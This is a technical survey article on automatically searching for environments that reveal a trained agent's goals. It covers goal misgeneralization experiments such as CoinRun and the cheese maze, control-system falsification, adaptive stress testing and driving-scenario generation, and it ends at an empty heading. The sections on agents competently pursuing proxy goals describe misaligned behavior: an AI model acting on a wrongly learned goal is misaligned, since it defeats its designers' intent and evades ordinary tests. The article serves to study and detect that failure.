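# Automated search for environments that reveal an agent's goals

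## Goals, proxy goals and hand-built tests, 2019 to 2022

Automated search for environments that reveal an agent's goals is a family of methods in which a program proposes an environment, runs a trained agent in it, scores what the agent did, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. The purpose is to learn what goal the agent is pursuing. Its behavior in training may not show this, because it may have learned the intended goal or a different one that called for the same actions in every training environment. The methods draw on the testing of control software and self-driving cars, the automatic generation of video game levels, training against adversarially chosen environments, and the inference of preferences from behavior. Researchers first demonstrated the problem with environments they designed by hand, and most of the vocabulary comes from those demonstrations.

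### Levels, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. A reward function R determines this reward from the state, action and next state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Researchers usually cap the length of an episode or multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, because a sum of rewards over infinitely many steps may not converge.

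For a long time, researchers tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the alternative, in which training and testing use different collections of levels. A level is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with its walls and objects in place, and the level space is the set of all levels under consideration. In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games from OpenAI, a program generates each level from a number, called the seed, that completely determines the level. The standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels and test it on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

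Later work on goals needs one more piece of notation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write θ for a level, π for a policy and

V^R(π; θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

for the return that π can expect in level θ under the reward function R, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. They keep R out of the description of the level, so that they can hold a maze fixed and ask how the same policy would fare under two different goals.

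### The cheese and the corner

Suppose a mouse learns to run mazes, earning a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze. Two reward functions fit the mouse's experience equally well, one for the intended goal of reaching the cheese and one for the proxy goal of reaching the corner. The best route is the same for both goals in every training maze, so a mouse that has learned the wrong goal collects as much reward as one that has learned the right goal, and more training on these mazes cannot correct the error.

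A maze with the cheese somewhere other than the corner can distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return under the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because the concern is a mouse that pursues the corner at the expense of the cheese, not the reverse. It also covers what a corner-seeking mouse could do, not what every such mouse will do. If the cheese happens to lie on a particular mouse's route to the corner, that mouse will eat it on the way, and its behavior in that level won't reveal its goal.

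In a new maze, the mouse may run to the cheese, run skilfully to the empty corner, or get stuck against a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the second outcome goal misgeneralization and the third a capability failure. It argues that an incompetent agent poses only a risk of accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

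Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in a hidden order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and scored far worse than a random policy, an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also tighten the definition of goal misgeneralization to require that the agent have the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

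The two failures are easy to tell apart by eye in a maze but may be hard to tell apart elsewhere, so Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion. It compares two probabilities for a recorded path τ through the environment. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over a list of possible reward functions and measures how likely the path would be for something pursuing one of them. The second, p_dev(τ), averages over simple fixed rules that map each observation to an action. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. They checked this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares. The probability of goal-directed behavior was 0.9999 for paths that ran to the goal's former location and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge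 that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### CoinRun and the mazes

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had sketched the experiment in 2019 and given advice on choosing the task. He said the task should contain many proxies for the reward, so that the agent could learn the wrong goal, but that they should be obvious enough for an experimenter to build test levels that separate each one from the reward. With too many proxies, nobody could tell which one the agent had learned.

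Langosco and colleagues followed this pattern with modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agents, neural networks that saw only the game's pixels, trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding hazards as competently as before. The experiment became the standard example of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the term.

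The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately, which a single success rate would have merged. An agent that died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level counted as a capability failure, measured on levels like those used in training. An agent that missed the coin but reached the end counted as a goal misgeneralization, measured on levels with the coin moved. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

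Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the goal generalize much better, and higher shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, though two of their own three grid worlds needed about 10%. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

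Langosco and colleagues carried out the cheese example as a maze experiment. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the agent did better on fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an imperfect guide to reward.

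*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later tested one of these networks, which had trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region, on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance between cheese, corner and fork predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Even at equal walking distance, it was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line. The network therefore had no single goal for a test to uncover. A tester who tried only mazes with the cheese near the fork would have passed it, while one who put the cheese far away might have concluded that it sought only the corner.

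Langosco and colleagues tested other kinds of proxy in two further games. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time. In the other, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

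### Where hand-built tests run out

Each of these tests began with a researcher's guess about the proxy, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that more than one guess may fit the agent's behavior. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level might be moving right, or it might be heading for the tall wall at the end. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these explanations, because the agent would run past it in either case. To tell them apart, they had to build another level with an end wall the agent could walk through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, which showed that it was moving right. However, the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, so the test also revealed a second proxy inside the same system.

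The work grows quickly with the number of candidates. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 298 agents on 24 objects, which combined four colors and six shapes. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs to see which object it reached first. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Shape usually counted for more than color, whereas the agent that took the yellow gem in the work of Langosco and colleagues had favored color, so one network's bias is a poor guide to another's. Even this large test can show preferences only among the listed colors and shapes. An attraction to some part of the maze would appear only as noise, if at all.

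Shah and colleagues describe the general difficulty in terms of features that stay fixed throughout training. Their hypothetical example is a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurant tables instead of arranging meetings the way its user prefers. Nobody thinks to test it with a pandemic, because the absence of one does not look like a feature of the training data. They note that varied training data helps only if someone anticipates the relevant kinds of variety, and that people often fail to do so even for image classification. They also concede that many of their examples, which they designed to produce the failure, are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest varying the fixed features systematically and measuring what fraction of them makes an agent pursue the wrong goal.

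### The parts of a search

To have a program vary the levels, researchers must specify a level space, a way to propose levels from it, a score, and constraints. The trained agent under test, called the target agent, does not change during the search. Video game designers arrived at much the same list. According to *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), search-based level generation requires a representation of the content, a search algorithm and an evaluation function, and the levels must also satisfy playability constraints.

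A search can only find levels that the generator can produce. If a maze generator always puts the cheese in the corner, no search over its output can reveal that a mouse is seeking the corner rather than the cheese. But a wide level space is too large to search exhaustively. A 13-by-13 grid in which any square may be wall or floor allows 2^169 layouts, more than 10^50, without counting the possible positions of the cheese.

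The simplest way to propose levels is to draw them at random. If one level in a million exposes the proxy goal, finding one takes a million episodes on average. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. Their remedy is to score each run by how close it came to failure, so that the search can move toward failures before it has found any. Evolutionary algorithms, the usual choice in game design, keep a population of levels, alter them at random and retain the highest-scoring ones.

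*Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) ranks the evaluation function, which scores each candidate, as the most important component of such a system. Suppose a maze scores well when the mouse's return is low. The mouse heads for the corner, so it gets nothing whether the cheese is moved to an open spot or sealed behind walls, and both mazes score equally well. So does a maze so tangled that the mouse gets lost. Only the maze with the cheese moved to an open spot gives evidence about the mouse's goal.

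A search can exclude the sealed maze by requiring a path from the mouse to the cheese. It can also require that a level be likely under a model of the environments the agent will meet in practice. That model must be based on something other than the training levels. The cheese was always in the same corner in training, so a model fitted to those mazes would give zero probability to every level that distinguishes between the goals.

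## Searching for failures in control systems and trained agents, up to 2019

By 2019, when Hubinger sketched a test for wrongly learned goals, engineers had spent about ten years automating a related search for cyber-physical systems. These are machines in which software steers a physical process, such as a car with an automatic transmission. The engineers usually have a written requirement and a simulator in which they can vary the starting conditions and the inputs over time. Each choice of conditions and inputs corresponds to a level, and the controller is the target agent. Falsification is the search for a choice that makes the controller break the requirement. Any violation counts, whatever its cause, and engineers designed the scores that guide the search accordingly.

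### From a requirement to a number

A simulator can check at the end of each run whether the controller met its requirement, but this verdict gives a search no guidance while every run passes, because a narrow pass looks the same as a comfortable one. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proposed replacing the verdict with a number, the robustness, which is roughly the size of the disturbance a signal can absorb before the verdict changes. The paper gives an example of two signals and the requirement that a signal which falls below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals meet the requirement, but one only just does, and a little noise makes it fail.

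The calculation starts from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can carry a time limit. Falsification research mostly uses a version called signal temporal logic. Its basic statements have the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the output of the simulator at time t, and the robustness ρ of such a statement is simply the value of h. A few rules then build up the robustness of longer requirements:

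- "not A" has the robustness of A with its sign reversed
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger
- "always A" has the lowest value that A reaches in the time window
- "eventually A" has the highest value that A reaches in the time window

If a car must always stay more than 5 m behind the car in front, and the simulator records distances of 12, 8 and 5.5 m, the margins are 7, 3 and 0.5 m. Because the requirement must always hold, the run's score is the lowest margin, 0.5. A positive score means the car met the requirement. A run with distances of 14, 9 and 4 m scores −1 and breaks it. Fainekos and Pappas proved that a positive score never overstates how far a signal can change and still meet the requirement. If a signal scores 0.5, every signal that stays within 0.5 of it also meets the requirement.

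Falsification then becomes a minimization problem. Write M(x₀, u) for the output that the simulator produces from the starting state x₀ and the input signal u. The search looks for the x₀ and u that make

ρ(φ, M(x₀, u))

as low as possible, where φ is the requirement, and it stops when the value falls below zero. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) rests its hill-climbing search on the fact that the sign of the score always agrees with the true-or-false verdict. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) credits this numerical reading of temporal logic with starting the whole line of research.

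Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a standard benchmark in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input is the position of the throttle and brake over 50 seconds. Since a signal can vary in infinitely many ways, testers describe it by a few control points and interpolate between them. This example uses seven for the throttle and three for the brake, so the search chooses ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the first 20 seconds and a score of about 0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds, which the requirement permits. Full throttle at all seven points gives 120.2 and a score of about −0.2, a violation. The first score is close to zero, so it identifies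 that input as a near miss even before the search finds a violation.

The score is hard to minimize. It is calculated by taking minimums and maximums, so it depends on a single critical moment in the run, and small changes at other times don't affect it. It has kinks and many local minima, and the simulator supplies no derivatives. It can also mix units. If the car must keep its distance and stay under a speed limit, the score is the smaller of a margin in meters and a margin in meters per second, and a search may focus only on whichever number happens to be smaller. Engineers have therefore tried many derivative-free optimizers, including Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to pick the next one.

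Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimizer with a language model. They gave it the names of the inputs and outputs, the output values from earlier runs and the critical moment in each, and asked for one new input at a time. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, the model needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. On six, it typically found a violation in the first simulation. A numerical optimizer has no earlier scores to use at that point, but a language model can use what it learned in training about throttles and speed.

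### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier accepts any violation of a requirement, however unlikely. In *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) required that a car at a pedestrian crossing never come closer than a set distance to another road user. A violation counts whether the pedestrian runs at the bumper or walks across. The researchers note that falsification exposes weaknesses but gives no statistical argument for safety.

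Adaptive stress testing searches for failures while taking into account how likely each disturbance is. It was first applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to cars. The method needs a probability model of the disturbances that the environment can produce, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or a sensor error. At each time step, a search algorithm picks the disturbance, which an ordinary simulation would pick at random. The algorithm's reward depends on how likely the disturbance was and on whether the run ends in failure. The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner controls the disturbances and the car is part of the learner's environment.

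The search algorithm can treat the simulator as a black box. The simulator only has to reset, advance one step under a given disturbance, return the probability of that step and whether a failure has occurred, and indicate when the run has ended. Because the algorithm sets every random element, the same sequence of disturbances always produces the same run, so the algorithm can use the sequence in place of the simulator's hidden state.

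The aim is to find the most likely run that ends in failure. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and a reward given step by step can represent it. Koren and colleagues used this reward:

- 0 when a collision occurs
- −10,000 − 1,000 × d if time runs out without one, where d is the distance between the car and the closest pedestrian
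- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how far the disturbance lies from the expected one

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one, in standard deviations, taking all its components into account. The expected disturbance has a penalty of log 1 = 0, and one that lies three standard deviations away has a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4. A run of 100 steps that are all ten standard deviations out has a total penalty of only about 240, while a run without a collision has a penalty of at least 10,000. The search therefore favors a very unlikely collision over no collision, and a more likely collision over a very unlikely one. The penalty of 1,000 per meter serves the same purpose as the robustness score, since it shows which of the failed attempts came closest to a collision.

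The reward uses M, a disturbance's distance from the mean in standard deviations, in place of its probability, and this affects which runs win. Koren and colleagues model disturbances with a normal distribution, so the log probability of a step falls with the square of M. Leaving aside a shared constant, ten steps at one standard deviation have a combined log probability of −5, while one step at ten standard deviations and nine undisturbed steps have −50. But the reward subtracts about 6.9 for the first run and only 2.4 for the second, so it ranks the less likely run higher. The winning run may therefore not be the most likely failure under the probability model.

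In Koren and colleagues' experiment, a car approached a crosswalk on an empty two-lane road at a desired speed of 25 miles per hour. It drove by an adapted version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, which treated the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind. At each step, the search chose a disturbance of six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for the errors in the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and estimates the value of each branch by playing it out at random. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes as input the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs a distribution over the next disturbance.

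Both algorithms found collisions in all three starting arrangements. A reward closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

| Starting arrangement | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep RL | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep RL | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the nearest lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
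| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for two arrangements, but the share is 43% when the pedestrian starts 4 m away. They also multiplied the average number of steps tree search took to find a collision in a single run by 100, the number of runs they thought necessary for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search found its first collision in the 4 m arrangement after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network used, though it still needed six and sixteen times as many as the network in the other two. The evidence that the network found more plausible collisions is stronger. Tree search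 could not reduce the sensor errors to exactly zero, and small errors add up over a long run, but the network's collisions were still more plausible in every arrangement when Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search rewards without those errors.

The most useful result was the collision with the smallest penalty. With the pedestrian 4 m away, the reward was −1.7, which means that almost nothing unusual happened. The pedestrian walked on and the car hit them. The driving rules ignored everyone outside the road, so the car had very little time to respond to a person stepping off the curb. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should look beyond the curb. In the other two arrangements, a pedestrian veered toward the car, and the collisions did not show how to improve the car. The researchers propose counting a collision as a failure only if the car is responsible, which requires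 a formal account of blame. Later work on driving scenarios directly addresses the problem of unavoidable and implausible failures.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Falsification and adaptive stress testing both depend on a measure of how close a run came to failing. For a trained agent, the only information available may be whether it failed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used only this pass-or-fail result in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They aimed to find a failure quickly and to estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

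Random testing is slow both to find rare failures and to measure how often they happen. To be reasonably confident that a car has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, its maker must drive it at least 100 million miles. In the experiments, a simulated humanoid trained to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. After 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training had used, a tester would still have about a 6.5% chance of having seen no falls.

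Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in two domains. In the first, a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom started each episode from a different standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 m. In the second, a racing simulator, twelve numbers described the shape of the track and the agent failed if it hit a wall. The search could choose the starting pose or the track, but only from the distribution the environment normally produced. The tester could not control anything else that varied, such as randomness in the agent's actions.

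Their central tool is a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. For each trial, they drew a fresh batch of random conditions, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. With a perfect predictor, it would be fastest to run the agent repeatedly on the single worst condition, but they sampled new conditions because the predictor is imperfect. Evaluating the predictor takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode. Batches ten times larger made the search about twice as fast, so the predictor's ranking was still informative among the conditions it rated most likely to cause failure.

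Such a predictor needs examples of failure to learn from, but the finished agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed far more often. They added the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions as inputs, so that the predictor could distinguish difficult conditions from weak versions of the agent. They used only the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, leaving out the earlier part of training, when the agent failed very frequently.

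A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose an early version of the humanoid falls 20% of the time from a crouched pose and 2% of the time from an upright one, while the finished version falls 0.02% and 0.002% of the time. A predictor trained only on the early version would overestimate the finished version's failure rates by a factor of 1,000. It would still rate the crouched pose as ten times more dangerous, and the search uses only the ranking. More generally, if the failure probability is the product of one factor that depends on the condition and another that depends on the version, errors in the second factor affect neither the search nor the estimate of the failure rate.

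Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each domain. In driving, random testing needed a median of about 1,000 episodes to produce a crash and the predictor needed 5, a speed-up of 198 times. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33 episodes, a speed-up of 3,100 times. The gain in computing time is smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Finding a crash took 2.7 hours with random testing and 1.1 minutes with the predictor, which was 27 times faster once training was included. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, which was 61 times faster with training included. They also tried a simpler method that replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, latest first. On the humanoid it needed a median of 10,000 episodes, and it found no failures for one agent, which had learned to cope with all of those conditions.

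#### An unbiased failure rate

A search that concentrates on dangerous conditions will see many more failures than a user would. To recover the ordinary failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, in which the tester draws conditions from a distorted distribution and weights each result to cancel the distortion. If p(x) is the normal probability density of a condition and q(x) is its density under the distorted distribution, then the estimate after n episodes is

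P̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] Cₜ

where Cₜ is 1 if the agent failed in episode t and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true rate for any q that gives some weight to every condition in which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from one attempt to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f is the true failure probability. Sampling from this q is easy: draw a condition in the normal way, keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.

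Suppose that 1% of tracks are hard and the agent crashes on 9% of them, while on the other 99% it crashes once in 10,000 episodes. The overall rate is about one crash in 1,000 episodes. The sampler keeps each track with a probability equal to the square root of its crash probability, so it keeps 30% of the hard tracks it draws and 1% of the easy ones. Hard tracks then make up 23% of the test, and the agent crashes about once in 48 episodes. Weighting each crash on a hard track by 0.043 and each crash on an easy track by 1.29 recovers the overall rate of about one in 1,000.

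If the predictor wrongly rates a kind of track as safe, the sampler will rarely try it. Usually the test will then include no crash on such a track, and the estimate will be too low. If the agent does crash there, that single result will carry a large weight and distort the estimate. Uesato and colleagues expect predictors trained on weaker versions of the agent to tend to overestimate failure, and for the humanoid they chose a design that raises the predicted chance of failure for poses unlike any in its records. They also suggest running a plain random test alongside and using its answer if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

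In practice, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agents, and 15,000 instead of about 510,000 for the humanoid agents. Uesato and colleagues take these results as evidence that the predictor had not missed a large class of failures, because a missed class would have made the estimates erratic.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as one picked at random from the 36. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training, whereas an agent's expected return usually climbs fairly steadily.

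#### What weaker versions cannot teach

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if the two kinds of failure look nothing alike. The assumption is reasonable for falls and crashes, because a pose that is hard to balance is hard for every version of the agent. It is less reasonable for a wrongly learned goal. The mouse that learned to run to the corner failed early in training by getting lost, so a predictor built from its records would pick out tangled mazes. Those failures would disappear as the mouse improved, and the records would contain no sign of the failure that remained.

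A further obstacle is that Uesato and colleagues search only within the distribution on which the agent trained, in deliberate contrast to work that attacks agents with unfamiliar inputs. This limit makes the failure rate meaningful, but for the mouse it excludes every maze where the cheese is not in the corner.

### Mazes and worlds that defeat trained agents

Several of the same researchers applied worst-case analysis to navigation. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched human performance on these mazes on average. To find out whether the maze generator had biases that this average hid, the researchers searched for the maze layouts on which the agents did worst.

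The agents failed catastrophically on some mazes, never reaching the goal, and many of these mazes were surprisingly simple. An agent with general navigation skills should be able to solve a simple maze, so failing one is more informative than failing a complicated maze, which suggests only that the maze was hard. The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with quite different network architectures. The training mazes may have left every agent with the same gap, but transfer alone does not show what the gap is. It could be a layout that no agent had learned to explore, a view that none could interpret, or a habit that all had picked up.

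In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Everett, Cobb and colleagues searched a compressed representation of worlds, because changing a map pixel by pixel is slow and most changes produce nonsense. They generated many worlds with a handcrafted program and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each world into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a world. They then adjusted the numbers to lower or raise the agent's reward, using either a form of Bayesian optimization or CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly samples candidates and shifts its sampling toward the best. The compressed space is quick to search, but the results are limited to worlds that resemble the ones the program produced.

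In a racing game, the search found a track with many sharp and unexpected corners on which the car crashed consistently and earned a reward of 0.13. On the best track, a plain, nearly rectangular shape, it earned 0.99. Everett and colleagues then trained new agents on tracks where the old ones had crashed more than half the time. The crash rate dropped from 0.11 to 0.04, but reward fell 5% because the new agents drove more slowly.

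Their other game shows a weakness in using low reward as the target. Four agents harvest resources, and a harvested resource grows back faster if other resources are nearby. The agents' average reward was 0.61. The search reduced it to 0.05 by spreading the resources so thinly that none grew back faster because of a neighbor, and raised it to 0.92 by removing walls and grouping the resources together. We learn little about the agents from either result. The sparse world had less to harvest, so even a perfect team would have done poorly there.

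### Skill, perception and goal

Each of these searches labels an outcome as a failure or not, either directly or by applying a threshold to a score. The label doesn't identify what went wrong. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same harm can have several causes. Glare may hide the car in front from the camera. If the tracking software doesn't compensate, the car may brake late, which matters only if it was following closely. A hardware fault, a situation the designers forgot to specify, or another road user's recklessness could cause an equally serious collision that looks much the same.

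Researchers in robot navigation ran into the same difficulty. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2019) compared classical and learned navigation agents, remarked that success rates "do not reveal why and how agents fail", and proposed finer measurements. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) studied agents that must find a named object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar building. The agents succeeded about 55% of the time, and the researchers had to watch the failures and sort them by hand. Some agents kept circling the same places, some passed the object without noticing it, and some searched steadily and found nothing. The last group included agents that went outdoors to look for a bed. Because the categories describe defects of exploration and perception, an agent that had learned to prefer open spaces would have been put in the same group as one that explored badly.

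Adaptive stress testing leaves slightly more evidence about the cause of a failure because it records the disturbances. A collision that requires large sensor errors points to perception, while one that requires none, like the collision with the pedestrian who kept walking, points to the driving rules. Koren and colleagues could read those rules and find the faulty line, but a neural network has no written rules to read. A failure label also doesn't distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. Telling them apart requires a comparison, such as a stress test that runs two systems on the same level.

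The robustness score can even steer a search away from the best evidence about an agent's goal. Suppose the mouse is required to come within one square of the cheese at some point, so its score is 1 minus its closest distance to the cheese in squares. In a large maze, a mouse that never gets closer than six squares scores −5, whether it is lost, cannot recognize the cheese or is running to the corner. A search could lower this score further by moving the cheese farther away. If the cheese is instead in plain view two squares from the route to the corner, the corner-seeking mouse runs past it and scores only −1. This run is much better evidence about the mouse's goal, because the mouse passed the cheese without stopping and reached the corner without trouble, but a search for the lowest score would choose the run that scored −5 instead.

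## Keeping generated driving scenarios possible, avoidable and likely, 2019 to 2026

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely crash, but the crashes it finds may be of little use to an engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that, in simulated tests of a car at a crosswalk, the search kept returning crashes that the car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian running into a car that had already stopped. It also kept returning the same kind of crash.

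### Blame and variety in the reward

Corso and colleagues dealt with the unpreventable crashes by assigning blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone on the road followed them. The rules set a minimum safe gap. If a car travels at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂ and reacts instantly, the gap is

d = v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

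where b₁ is the braking that the rear car must manage and b₂ is the hardest braking available to the front car. Corso and colleagues set both to about 6.9 m/s², so a car at 10 m/s needs 7.3 m to stop behind something stationary. A slower reaction adds to the gap. When the gap is too small both along and across the road, each party must respond in a set way, for example by braking at no less than a given rate. A party that does so is not to blame for the crash.

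Under the new reward, a crash counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. If a run ends without such a crash, the penalty depends on the share of improper steps instead of the distance to the pedestrian. This is meant to steer the search toward runs with more improper responses. The printed formula subtracts the share, which would push the search the other way, but this is probably a sign error, since the results went in the intended direction.

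The researchers trained a search policy with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each policy. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most crashes. With the new one, the car behaved improperly at some point in every run that ended in a crash, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. Crashes from the original search typically involved a pedestrian walking into the side of a car that was slowing down, while those from the new search typically involved sensor errors that kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

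To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues gave the search a higher reward for crashes whose paths lay far from those of crashes it had already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach within 0.5 m as a failure. With the original reward, all 25 failures came from a pedestrian approaching the stopped lead car. With the new one, the lead car caused four and the second car, following too closely, caused six. Pedestrians still caused the other 15, so variety alone did not remove the unpreventable cases. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to later work.

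Judging crashes by blame also has a drawback, because the rules cover a car's response only once the situation has become dangerous. A car that drives fast past people waiting at a curb, and brakes as hard as the rules require when one of them steps out, is not to blame under these rules. A search that uses them would discard the crash, although a more careful driver would have slowed down beforehand.

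### Three meanings of "realistic"

Engineers may reject a scenario as unrealistic for any of three reasons. It may be physically impossible, like a car sliding sideways into the next lane. It may end in a crash that no competent driver could have avoided. Or it may hardly ever happen on a road.

These complaints are independent. Cars waiting at red lights are commonly hit from behind, and the waiting car could not have prevented the crash. A sofa on an empty highway in clear daylight is rare, but any attentive driver would steer around it. A search therefore needs a separate test for each property, and each test discards some crashes that an engineer would want to see.

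### Limits on motion

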